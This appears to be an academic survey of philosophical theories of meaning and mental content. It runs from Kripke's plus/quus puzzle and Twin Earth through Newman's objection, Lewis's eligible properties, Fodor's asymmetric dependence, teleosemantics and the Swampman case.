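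This reply does not work for experts who reject a rule after careful thought. In 1985 Vann McGee published what he took to be a counterexample to modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "If A, then B". Before the American election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Someone who had seen the polls could reasonably believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But they could not reasonably conclude that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, since in that case Carter would almost certainly have won. McGee may be wrong about the rule, but he clearly understands "if". Williamson also describes a logician whose unusual theory leads him to reject some sentences of the form "Every F is F".

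We could require only that a person make most of the inferences in some group, but then we would have to choose the group. Or perhaps people like McGee do have the disposition to infer, but their theories prevent them from acting on it.

### Plus and quus

Dispositions face a more general challenge from Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose Leila has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers "125". Kripke imagines a sceptic who suggests that, in the past, she may have meant quus by "plus":

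x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All Leila's earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If she meant quus, she should now have said "5". The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition.

A natural answer is that Leila was disposed to say "125" all along, even though nobody had asked her. But her dispositions, like the gambler's, may include mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry the one, she is disposed to answer "115". If she means whatever function fits her dispositions, then 115 is the right answer for that function, and she has made no mistake.

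Her dispositions also don't cover every sum. If she wrote down one digit per second, adding two numbers with a trillion digits each would take her more than 30,000 years, so she is not disposed to give their sum. Her dispositions therefore fit addition, but they also fit a function that matches addition except that it gives 5 for all numbers of that size. The same problem arose in the fishing village with pennants that nobody would ever fly.

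We could say that she would give the sum if she lived long enough and had a big enough brain. Kripke replied that this is true only if she already means addition. If she meant the other function, a bigger brain would help her answer "5".

A conceptual role theorist might look to rules instead of answers. One rule that holds for addition is:

x plus the number after y = the number after (x plus y)

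This rule excludes quus. Since 56 quus 56 is 112, the rule would require 56 quus 57 to be 113, but it is 5. But the sceptic can ask what Leila means by "the number after", because she has applied that phrase only to a limited range of numbers too. The rule helps only if some words get their meanings without further rules.

### Attempts to repair the dispositional account

Båve (2019), in *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions*, thinks that Kripke's example has misled people by making meaning depend on a difficult task. Someone can mean addition and be bad at it. What we should require is something so easy that nobody who has the concept could get it wrong. For "and", Båve proposes roughly that a person has the concept if she has some concept c for which the following is true often enough over a long enough period. For any propositions p and q:

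- if she considered inferring p, or q, from the proposition that joins them with c, and had no motivating reason against it, she would immediately do so;
- if she considered inferring the joined proposition from p and q, and had no motivating reason against it, she would immediately do so.

A motivating reason is something a thinker believes that leads her to hold back, whether or not it is a good reason. This accounts for the logicians, whose theories give them such reasons, and for the traveller who accepts each claim in her guidebook but not their conjunction. For sentences too long to think about, Båve replies that nobody ever considers the inference. He allows for occasional misfiring neurons by requiring only that the conditions hold often enough.

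Båve's account of "and" is probably the best available, but it doesn't fully answer Kripke's objection. Imagine a word "quand" that works like "and" unless the sentences it joins contain more than a trillion words, in which case nothing follows from it. To distinguish the two, Båve needs it to be true that Leila would make the inference if she could consider sentences that long. But what she would infer depends on how we imagine changing her brain, and we seem entitled to imagine a change that keeps her meaning "and" only if she already means it.

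Båve's conditions also mention propositions, beliefs and inferences. As he says, this does not make them circular as an account of one concept, since "and" does not appear in them. But a reduction of content would have to replace these notions too. Because almost any belief could give someone a reason not to make an inference, the conditions that replaced them would probably connect "and" with a large part of what that person believes.

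Podlaskowski (2010), in *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, tries to answer another of Boghossian's objections, which concerns concepts such as *magpie*. Someone may come to think that there are magpies about because she sees one, because she finds droppings, or because of some odd association. Boghossian argued that a dispositional account needs conditions in which none of her background beliefs could mislead her, but that the list of beliefs to exclude is endless and would have to mention beliefs. Podlaskowski replies that the account should include the effects of these beliefs instead of excluding them. On his view, the move from "There are magpie droppings here" to "There are magpies about" is a disposition, and the content of *magpie* depends on a network of such dispositions.

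Podlaskowski shows how to describe one belief's effect on another without referring to the content of either. But he still requires the dispositions to operate in appropriate conditions, and admits that without this requirement nothing would settle which dispositions fix content. He does not say what those conditions are, and he sets Kripke's objections aside. If every connection in the network helps fix content, the original problem about Priya and Tom also remains.

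The philosopher Jared Warren proposed a more detailed repair in 2020, which Guardo describes in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*. Leila cannot add two numbers with a trillion digits, but she is disposed to add the digits in each column and carry correctly, and these small dispositions together settle an answer. To exclude mistakes, Warren counts only answers that she would give in the great majority of normal situations and would tend to repeat if she checked them. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with how her mind works, and Warren appeals to the conditions in which human minds evolved to say what counts as interference. So if Leila says "115" when tired but usually arrives at "125", the answer that counts is "125".

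Guardo grants for the sake of argument that all this gives the right answers, but he asks why these dispositions, and not others, should determine what Leila means. She may also be disposed to answer "5" when she is drugged, and that is just as much a fact about her. Warren cannot say that her sober dispositions count because they lead to correct answers, since which answers are correct depends on what she means. If he says they count because she would have them in ideal conditions, he has to choose between different ideals, and it is hard to justify the choice without mentioning addition. Appealing to ordinary conditions does not help with enormous numbers, where she has only a collection of small dispositions, which Guardo compares to owning the bricks for a house that nobody has built.

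Guardo's demand is fair. As he points out, neuroscientists who identify our store of general knowledge with facts about the neocortex can defend their choice, partly by showing what happens when that area is damaged. A dispositionalist might try something similar. Leila's sober dispositions explain why she corrects herself and accepts other people's corrections, and why a shopkeeper can rely on her to count the change, whereas what she would say when drugged explains very little. Guardo would object that this leaves out what makes "125" correct. But he is discussing accounts meant to analyse the concept of meaning, and a reduction need not do that. He also does not claim to have answered every defence, so his argument is best understood as a challenge that dispositionalists have yet to meet.

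Berg (2025) adds new cases in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*. Suppose Leila keeps checking the same sum, and consider a rule on which she gives the quus answer on prime-numbered attempts and adds on all others. If she always adds, she departs from this rule only on the prime-numbered attempts, which make up 25 of the first 100 but under 8 per cent of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. Warren's test of repeated checking therefore fits this strange rule as well as it fits addition.

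In a more ordinary case of Berg's, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches may call both "elms" every time she checks, even in good light and with a clear head. Warren's account implies that by "elm" she means elm or beech, but if a botanist corrected her, she would probably say she had been wrong. We could count her willingness to defer to botanists among her dispositions. Berg replies that the standard of correctness would then lie outside her, and we would have to explain what sets it. Agreement with other speakers would be a clear standard, but a whole village might mistake a cow for a horse on a foggy night.

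Lewis's distinction between straight and bent rules would exclude quus, "quand" and the rule about prime numbers, if we accept that distinction as basic. It would help less with the elms, since a word for both kinds of tree is not especially bent. And we could not use it to decide whether Tom has to infer "mammal" from "whale" to mean what Priya means.

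## Whether conceptual role can settle reference and truth

Even if we had a complete list of the inferences, perceptions and actions that make up the conceptual role of the word "water", we could still ask whether they determine what the word refers to, and so which of Smith's beliefs about water are true.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined Twin Earth, a distant planet almost exactly like ours. Some people there speak English and call the liquid in their lakes "water". It looks and tastes like water but consists of a different chemical, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Oscar₁ is an English speaker on Earth in 1750, and Oscar₂ is his counterpart on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings and inner speech, and they draw the same conclusions from sentences containing "water". No chemist on either planet could yet tell the two liquids apart. Putnam nevertheless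 holds that Oscar₁'s word refers to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ.

His reason is that someone who points to a glass and says "This is water" presupposes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people around her call "water". Scientists may take a long time to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. If Oscar₁ had come across some XYZ and called it "water", he would have made a mistake nobody could have detected at the time.

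Because human bodies contain a lot of water, Oscar₂ cannot be an exact physical copy of Oscar₁. Another of Putnam's examples largely avoids this difficulty. In it, Twin Earth's pans are made of molybdenum, and people there call molybdenum "aluminum" and aluminium "molybdenum". A metallurgist could tell the metals apart, but neither Oscar could. Oscar₁'s word "aluminum" still refers to aluminium, and Oscar₂'s to molybdenum.

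If Putnam is right, two people's words can have the same internal role and refer to different things. This is a problem for any version of conceptual role semantics, such as Rapaport's, on which internal connections alone determine reference. It is not an immediate problem for Harman, who counts perception and action as part of conceptual role, because Oscar₁ sees and drinks H₂O while Oscar₂ sees and drinks XYZ. It also doesn't refute Block, who explains reference separately.

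One could instead say that both Oscars use "water" to mean a colourless, odourless liquid, so that the word is true of both H₂O and XYZ whichever Oscar uses it. In favour of this, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they would explain the word, and react to other people's use of it, in the same way. But the same reasoning suggests that a prospector who can't distinguish gold from pyrite is right to call both "gold", which is hard to believe.

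### Burge's patient

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a man who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up his belief.

Burge then imagines that the man had lived in a different community. His body has the same history, and he hears and says the same words until he reports his fear to the doctor. But in this community doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh. Since the word does not mean arthritis there, Burge concludes that the man has no beliefs about arthritis. What he tells the doctor could well be true, whereas in the original story it is false, and the only relevant difference is how other people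 use the word.

This example threatens some versions of conceptual role semantics that Twin Earth does not threaten. The man has the same swollen joints in both stories and may take the same pills for them, so his concept's role would have to include other speakers as well as the physical things he deals with. Sellars and Brandom can accept this easily, because they already explain meaning through shared norms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a word's meaning could still be its inferential role if the community determines that role. Block suggests that the causal chain from arthritis to the man's word might run through people who know more about the disease, or that meaning might have a third, social factor.

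Some philosophers reply that the patient has his own concept, which applies to his thigh, so his original belief was true. His reaction to the doctor counts against this, because he seems to accept that he was wrong about his thigh, not just that he and the doctor use a word differently. But his willingness to accept correction does not by itself determine what he means, since he has it in both stories.

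### Swapping what words refer to

The next argument does not need a second planet or community. Imagine a tiny world that contains only Felix, who is a cat, Rex, who is a dog, and Polly, who is a parrot. Felix and Polly are asleep, and Rex is watching Felix. Here are two ways to interpret a language that describes this world:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
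| "Felix" | refers to Felix | refers to Rex |
| "Rex" | refers to Rex | refers to Felix |
| "Polly" | refers to Polly | refers to Polly |
| "is a cat" | true of Felix | true of Rex |
| "is asleep" | true of Felix and Polly | true of Rex and Polly |
| "is watching" | true of Rex and Felix, in that order | true of Felix and Rex, in that order |

"Felix is a cat" is true on the ordinary interpretation. On the swapped one, "Felix" refers to Rex and "is a cat" is true of Rex, so the sentence is still true. "Rex is a cat" is false on both interpretations, and "Rex is watching Felix" is true on both.

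The same holds for every other sentence in the language. Let h be the function that swaps Felix and Rex and leaves Polly alone. A name that used to refer to x now refers to h(x), and a predicate F that used to be true of x is now true of h(x). Therefore:

F is now true of h(x) if and only if F used to be true of x.

This shows that simple sentences keep their truth values, and a similar argument covers relations like "is watching". Sentences that contain "and" or "not" also keep their truth values, because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. So do sentences with "everything" or "something", because h neither adds objects to the world nor removes any.

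Waking Felix up would not expose the swap, because we can apply h in every possible situation, so that "is asleep" is true of Rex whenever Felix is asleep. Putnam later gave a more elaborate example, in which "cat" refers to cherries in some situations, but "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same situations as before. So even if conceptual role determined the truth conditions of every sentence, it might leave the reference of names and predicates open.

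The swap doesn't affect inference, because any rule that never led from truth to falsehood still never does. It doesn't change what anyone is disposed to say either, since we have only reinterpreted the words. So if an interpretation only has to make a speaker's beliefs true and her inferences truth-preserving, the swapped interpretation is as good as the ordinary one.

### Newman's objection

The British mathematician Max Newman had made a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know the structure of the unperceived world but not its intrinsic character. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) says that two collections have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that members of the first stand in some relation exactly when their partners in the second stand in some other relation. For example, we could draw a dot for each person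 in a group and join two dots with a line whenever the people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like being acquainted.

Newman's objection is that we say almost nothing about a collection if we say only that some relation gives it a certain structure. Take a teaspoon, the Moon, Felix and the Eiffel Tower, and define a relation R as follows:

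x has R to y if and only if x is the teaspoon and y is the Moon, Felix or the Eiffel Tower.

These four things now have the structure of a manager and three assistants. We could find a relation that gives them any other four-member structure in the same way. So if we learn that a collection has such a structure but know nothing else about the relation, we learn only how many members the collection has.

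Having a conceptual role is not trivial in this way, because the links between Smith's thoughts are particular causal relations that most physical systems do not contain. The problem arises if we say that his thoughts are about whatever has a matching structure, since any collection with enough members has one. The same problem affects Lewis's technique for defining mental states together. The toy formula about rain is informative because it mentions dark clouds, umbrellas and causing. If we replaced those words with variables too, a large enough pile of sand could make the formula true.

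One possible reply is that only real relations count, and R is not real because we made it up from a list. Newman thought this reply would force Russell to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, which he could not do by appealing to structure. Russell accepted Newman's objection.

### Roles that reach into the world

The most direct response is to include a word's connections with things outside the thinker in its conceptual role. Felix often causes people to say "Felix", but Rex rarely does. If the role of "Felix" includes this connection, and the connection helps fix what the name refers to, we can reject the swapped interpretation.

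The proposal is that the causal connection itself fixes reference, whatever the word "cause" refers to. A critic therefore misses the point by reinterpreting "cause" as well, so that "Felix causes people to say 'Felix'" comes out true on the swapped interpretation.

*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection can be turned into a challenge to every causal theory of perception. If so, adding perception to a concept's role might not help settle what the concept refers to. But someone who explains reference through causes need not share Russell's view that we know only the structure of things, so it is not obvious that the objection applies to their account.

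The main difficulty is saying which outside connections count. Block describes an astronaut from Earth who lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water." At that moment his word "water" is connected with XYZ, but Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false. Harman therefore counts only the word's connections in its normal context. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, so Harman lets the role of Putnam's word "elm" extend to experts who can. Block adds the case of someone who overhears a conversation about Aristotle, misunderstands most of it, and can still refer to him. To allow for this, the role of the name would have to extend back through other speakers to ancient Greece.

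Block suspects that Harman has simply moved a theory of reference into his account of conceptual role. The part of Harman's conceptual role that lies inside the skin is the internal role that Block accepts, and the rest looks like an ordinary account of how words refer. If so, their disagreement is largely verbal. A reduction would still need to explain why the astronaut's usual surroundings count and his present ones don't, without appealing to what he normally refers to as "water". Theories that explain content through causes, information or biological function try to explain this.

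Extending roles in this way also creates a problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the role of "water" would depend partly on chemistry the thinker may know nothing about. Someone in Oscar₁'s position could not tell by reflection which of two contents his thought had, which may make it harder to explain how he reasons with it.

### Two-factor theories

Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, describes two-factor content as an ordered pair:

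⟨reference or truth conditions, internal role⟩

Philosophers often call the first factor wide content and the second narrow content. The two Oscars' thoughts have the same narrow content but different wide content.

Block argues that psychologists need narrow content by imagining a tour bus on which half the passengers come from Earth and half from Twin Earth. Their genes, and everything that has stimulated the surfaces of their bodies, are alike in all relevant ways. The passengers from Earth prefer drinking water to drinking petrol, while the others have no preferences about water but have the corresponding preference about XYZ. If psychologists classified preferences only by wide content, they would have to attribute this difference to something that had made no difference to anyone's brain. Block thinks this would conflict with how psychologists normally explain variation between people.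 His argument is a good reason to recognise something that the passengers share, but it does not show that what they share is a kind of content.

Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction". If we take away a thought's connection with the world, what remains need not be content, just as we do not get colourless redness by taking the colour away from red. Block replies that he does not mind whether we call it content. When one man hits another, he moves his fist, and he could have moved it in the same way and hit nobody. Moving the fist is the aspect of the hitting that does not depend on the other man, and Block thinks narrow content is similarly the aspect of a thought's content that does not depend on anything outside the thinker. He adds that narrow content determines a function from a thinker's surroundings to what her words refer to. For "water", two of its values are:

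f(Earth) = H₂O

f(Twin Earth) = XYZ

Fodor and Lepore asked what keeps a thought's conceptual role aligned with its truth conditions. If the two are independent, a thought could apparently have the role of "4 is a prime number" and the truth conditions of "Water is wet". Someone would then use the thought in arithmetic, even though it would be true because water is wet.

This is most damaging to Colin McGinn, who held that the factors must be independent. Toribio (1997) objects in *Twin Pleas* that we could not then explain why people's behaviour usually succeeds. Smith's belief that the tap is on the left makes him reach to the left, and he gets a drink because the belief is true. If nothing connected what makes him reach with what makes the belief true, his success would look like a coincidence.

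Block holds that conceptual role determines how a word refers, though not what it refers to. He uses an example from Kripke. If historians discovered that the man behind the stories about Moses was a travelling fig merchant who had made them all up about himself, we would say that Moses never did those things, not that he never existed. According to Block, our readiness to say this is part of the name's conceptual role. It shows that "Moses" refers to the man at the start of a certain causal chain, even if the biblical description does not fit him.

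Toribio replies that this tells philosophers which theory of reference is correct, but not how a thinker's own abilities connect her with things. That is true, but Block's suggestion still partly answers Fodor and Lepore. Many people would stop calling a liquid "water" if they learnt that it was made of something quite different from ordinary samples. Nothing similar is true of "4", which we use to count things of any kind. So it is implausible to pair a numeral's role with truth conditions about a liquid.

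A reduction would have to describe these patterns without semantic terms, which is harder. What people say about the fig merchant is evidence about what "Moses" refers to only if we already understand their other words. Even then, we would need to explain why being ready to say these things makes one causal chain the right one. Block's explanation needs a theory of the second factor, and he leaves open which one.

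### Deflationism about truth

So far we have assumed that truth and reference are substantial relations between words and the world, which a theory of meaning has to explain. Deflationists deny this. On their view, there is nothing more to truth than the following schema, in which any sentence can replace "p":

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

The word "true" is useful because it lets us endorse many propositions at once, for example by saying that everything the Pope says is true. Reference has a schema like the one for truth, and one of its instances is that "Felix" refers to Felix. Horwich and other deflationists can therefore explain meaning through use and derive truth conditions from the truth schema, without a further theory.

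This seems a reasonable response to the demand that a speaker prove her own word "Felix" refers to Felix rather than Rex. She can answer only in words she understands, and nobody has given her a reason to doubt the obvious answer. But the schema applies only to sentences that already express propositions. It specifies when the proposition that it is raining is true, but a reduction has to explain what makes "It is raining" express that proposition.

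Deflationism also leaves a problem about other speakers' sentences. To say when Oscar₂'s sentence "There is water in the lake" is true, we first have to translate it. If we go by internal role, we should translate it with the same English sentence. We would then have to say that he is wrong, even if he is standing in the lake, because it contains XYZ rather than water. To avoid this, we could include his surroundings in the role of his word "water", but then we must again say which surroundings count.

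Another solution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Horwich, is to treat "water" as roughly equivalent to "the colourless, odourless liquid in our lakes and rivers". The word then has the same meaning on both planets, but its reference differs because "our" refers to different people on each. This works fairly well for words but is less satisfying for beliefs, because we distinguish beliefs partly by what would make them true, and the two Oscars' beliefs about "water" are true in different circumstances.

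### Lewis's eligible properties

Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* offers a different response. Suppose our words refer to whatever would make our whole theory of the world true, or as nearly true as possible. Putnam's arguments suggest that almost any world with enough things in it allows many such interpretations. Lewis added that some properties are more natural than others, and so more eligible to be meant. On his view, the best interpretation balances making our theory true against assigning eligible referents to our words.

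In a larger world, "cat" as ordinarily interpreted is true of animals that resemble each other in many ways. If we randomly shuffled which objects our words apply to, "cat" might be true of Rex, the Moon and some teaspoons, which have very little in common. Eligibility rules out this interpretation for much the same reason that straight grammars are better than bent ones. It also answers Newman's objection, because the relation R we made up for the teaspoon is not at all natural.

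Eligibility does not always favour the ordinary interpretation. H₂O and XYZ are equally natural, so eligibility can explain why Oscar₁'s word refers to just one of them, but not why it refers to H₂O. It may also fail to rule out mirror-image interpretations. If we swapped hot with cold and adjusted everything connected with them, the new interpretation might be nearly as natural as the old one. We would still need causal connections in these cases. It is also unclear whether arthritis is a more natural category than the broader group of ailments in Burge's other community.

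Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that Lewis's solution also requires a real division between natural and arbitrary classes. If the most natural properties are those of basic physics, such as mass and charge, the definition of *cat* in terms of them would be enormously long, and some strange property might have a shorter one. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, considers one response, "macronaturalism", which treats some properties of larger things as natural too. This seems sensible for cats and water, though it makes the list of basic facts longer and less tidy.

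Scholars disagree about whether Lewis held this theory. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, argues that it was never his considered view, while Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, cite his letters as evidence that it was. The theory is worth considering either way. A reductionist may use it, because it doesn't define naturalness in terms of meaning. But anyone who uses it accepts that conceptual role alone doesn't fix reference, which also depends on what the world is like.

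### What conceptual role may still explain

Even if conceptual role does not fix reference, it may explain why expressions differ in cognitive significance, which is how an expression affects someone's reasoning. For example, it may explain why Maya has different attitudes to table salt and sodium chloride.

Aydede gives a more dramatic example. Sons generally avoid marrying their mothers. Oedipus seems to be an exception, because he sought to marry his mother, Jocasta. But he did not think of her as his mother, and would have behaved very differently if he had. Psychologists can preserve the generalisation by taking into account how a son thinks of the woman, not just who she is.

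Roles can also explain what people with different wide contents have in common. When the two Oscars are thirsty, they both go to the well, and it would be odd to explain this in two unrelated ways because of a chemical difference that neither knows about. But ordinary people differ in many of their beliefs, so explaining their behavior this way requires roles they can share, which brings back the problem of selecting the connections that matter.

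Logical words may be a partial exception to the limits on conceptual role. When we swapped Felix and Rex, we changed what the names and predicates stood for, but "and", "not" and "every" kept their usual meanings. If the rules for "and" preserve truth, they determine when sentences containing it are true. But this assumes we can already tell which states count as accepting a sentence, and that can depend on how we interpret the states. A circuit that computes "and" on one reading of its voltages computes "or" on another.

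## Explaining content through causes, information or function

A fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in a car's tank without making any inferences. Its needle points to "half" because the tank is half full. Several philosophers hope to explain what thoughts are about in a similar way, starting from relations between brain states and things in the world. Fodor denied that inferences contribute to content, but Rupert notes in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases* that, for Fodor, other beliefs can help connect a thought with its object, as when Smith infers from a hoofprint that a horse has passed. A theory of this kind might also explain why the astronaut's word "water" refers to the liquid he grew up with and not to the XYZ around him.

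### Carrying information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the most careful account of the relevant relation in 1981. A state of type R carries the information that C is the case when, given certain background conditions:

P(C | R) = 1

If doorbells in Smith's street ring only when someone presses them, a ringing bell carries the information that someone is at the door. If squirrels start pressing them too, it no longer carries that information. A signal can carry information about something that does not cause it, since both might have a common cause. This account of information uses no semantic notions, only how things in the street depend on each other.

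However, a state carries far more information than it represents. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, points out that if someone's state carries the information that there is a tuba in front of her, it also carries the information that there is a brass instrument there. But she may recognise the tuba without knowing what brass instruments are. Dretske's answer was to count as content only the most specific information to which the state is causally sensitive. Another difficulty is that the fuel gauge also carries information about the current in its wire, and Smith's visual states carry information about the light reaching his eyes. Yet when he sees a chair across the room, he represents a chair rather than a pattern of light, which is why he walks over and sits on it.

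Like Grice's natural meaning, this relation leaves no room for falsehood, because R never occurs without C while the background conditions hold.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose Smith walks past a field on a clear afternoon and sees a horse. This activates a vehicle in his brain, which we can call HORSE. That night he sees a cow there in the dark, which also activates HORSE. We want to say that he was right in the afternoon and wrong at night. But if HORSE means whatever causes it, it means *horse or cow in the dark*, and he was right both times. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It arises even without a mistake, since a saddle in a shop window may make Smith think of horses although he does not take it for one.

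If HORSE means whatever causes it in good conditions, we have to say which conditions are good. As Ryder argues, we seem to need to know what a state represents before we can do that. People recognise horses best in daylight, for example, but stars best in the dark. Choosing whatever correlates best with HORSE does not help, because that may be *horse nearby in good light*, which is not what Smith thinks when he thinks of a horse.

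Dretske's early solution was that a state's content depends on the information it carried while the person was learning. If Smith learnt to recognise horses only from horses, a cow that later activates HORSE causes an error. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also pointed out that a cow seen in the dark the day before Smith's training ended would have activated HORSE too. So it is unclear why we should say he learnt to represent horses, rather than horses or cows in the dark. His teacher may have intended him to learn about horses, but a reduction cannot appeal to the content of the teacher's intention.

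### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his theory as three conditions, which for Smith's case are roughly these. HORSE means *horse* if:

1. it is a law that horses cause HORSE;
2. anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, and not the other way round;
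3. this dependence holds now, and is not just a matter of how the connections arose.

If horses stopped activating HORSE in Smith, cows in the dark would presumably stop too, because they activate it only when he mistakes them for horses. But if he bought a torch and cows stopped activating it, horses still would. The cow's effect therefore depends on the horse's effect and not the reverse, so HORSE means *horse*, and Smith was wrong at night. HORSE doesn't mean *saddle* either, because the saddle makes him think of horses only because horses do. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they had earlier salivated at food, even though salivating does not mean food.

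It is hard to find a brain that meets these conditions. A surgeon with an electrode could activate HORSE in Smith whether or not horses had any effect on it. Another problem is that HORSE might mean the patterns of light that horses send to his eyes. If horses changed colour and shape overnight, they might stop activating HORSE, but the old patterns would still activate it. Fodor replied that no particular pattern is necessary, since a neigh, a hoofprint or a newspaper report could also make Smith think that there is a horse about. The list of possible patterns is endless, and he thought that such an open-ended list could not figure in a law. This defence is reasonable for beliefs but, as Ryder notes, it fails for simple perceptual states that depend on a fixed set of stimuli.

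A more basic worry is why the dependence should run in only one direction. The natural explanation, that the cow activates HORSE because Smith mistakes it for a horse, already assumes that HORSE means *horse*. Suppose instead that both animals set off the same detector of large four-legged shapes. Disabling the detector would then remove both effects, and changing how one animal looks would remove only that animal's effect. Nothing in this mechanism makes the cow's effect depend on the horse's, so Fodor owes an explanation of the asymmetry that does not mention content.

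In 1999 Rupert proposed a simpler theory for concepts of natural kinds, such as animals and chemicals, on which a concept refers to the kind whose members activate it most efficiently. Suppose Smith has met 10 horses, of which 9 activated HORSE, and 300 cows, of which 30 did. Cows have activated it more often, but HORSE refers to horses because they activated it 90 per cent of the time and cows only 10 per cent. The surgeon matters only if she actually operates. But a child may think of a pig every time someone asks her which animal goes "oink", and only sometimes when she sees a real pig. On Rupert's theory, her concept might refer to the question.

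### Content from function

A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" is wrong because its function is to show how much petrol there is, even if it can no longer do so. Dretske later used this idea to explain error in thought, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A gauge gets its function from the intentions of engineers, so a reduction needs functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions. Biology seems to provide them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and so helps explain why we have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even for a heart that has stopped. Theories that explain content through such functions are called teleosemantic.

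It can be hard to determine what something's function is. Dretske discussed bacteria that carry tiny magnets, which lead them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

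Ruth Millikan argues that a representation's content depends on whatever uses it, which she calls its consumer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives her example of a beaver that slaps its tail on the water, causing other beavers to dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. Most splashes could be false alarms, as long as there was danger often enough for the habit of diving to survive. Millikan's theory therefore does not need Dretske's probability of 1. She calls the conditions that explain a system's past successes "Normal", and they may be rare. For example, meeting an egg is Normal for sperm even though few of them do.

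Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies but can be pellets that an experimenter rolls past. On Millikan's theory, the user of the frog's visual state is the system that catches prey. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the state means *there is frog food here*, and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. Fodor objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things always went together in the ancestral pond, natural selection could not have favoured responding to one rather than the other. Defenders reply that a heart's pumping and thumping also go together, yet only the pumping helped animals survive. This does not settle the frog's case, because frogs got food by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both descriptions pick out something that contributed to their survival.

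Karen Neander disagreed with Millikan, holding that a perceptual state represents what the sensory system evolved to respond to. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutrition, so they cannot have evolved to respond to it. The frog's state therefore means something like *small, dark, moving thing*, and a frog that snaps at a pellet sees it accurately. Error is still possible, because a frog with certain brain damage will snap at the experimenter's hand. Neander's description fits better with how neuroscientists explain vision, while Millikan's explains why snapping benefits the frog. David Papineau thinks that nothing determines which description is correct for frogs. This is plausible, but it would be worrying if what Smith thinks were equally indeterminate.

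Paul Pietroski used imaginary animals called kimu to illustrate an implausible consequence of Millikan's view. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things cause. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorfs, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorfs this way, even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. It is easier to say that the kimu sees red, as Neander would.

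It is also unclear how evolution could give anyone a concept of quarks or of tomorrow. Millikan (1989) allows that a thing can get its function from the mechanism that produced it. An octopus's skin can match a seabed that no octopus has seen before, and the new pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus, because the mechanism that produced it has that function. Similarly, a mechanism that evolved for learning to recognise faces can give Smith a concept of his friend's face. This seems a promising explanation of concepts of faces and animals, but nobody has yet shown how to extend it to concepts of quarks.

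### A duplicate with no history

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of Smith. The duplicate looks up at the clouds and says, "It is raining." Davidson described a case like this in 1987, and philosophers call the creature Swampman. Natural selection did not shape its heart or its brain, so on Millikan's theory its heart has no function and its inner states have no content. It therefore has no belief about the weather, true or false. On Fodor's theory its inner states do have content, because his conditions concern how causal connections currently depend on each other.

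Most people find it incredible that Swampman believes nothing, since he behaves just like Smith. Dretske tried to weaken this reaction by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car. The part that looks like a fuel gauge doesn't move when the tank fills up. We are tempted to call it broken, even though nobody designed it to do anything. Millikan and Neander add that they are explaining what content is, not what we would say about strange cases. Swampman's states might resemble beliefs without being beliefs, much as XYZ looks just like water but isn't.

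These replies show that our reactions to Swampman do not refute teleosemantics, but they do not show that history is necessary for content. The replies are least convincing about experience. If a ripe tomato gives Swampman the same sensation it gives Smith, it presumably seems to Swampman that something is red, and that experience seems to have content. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman has any sensations, which is even harder to believe.

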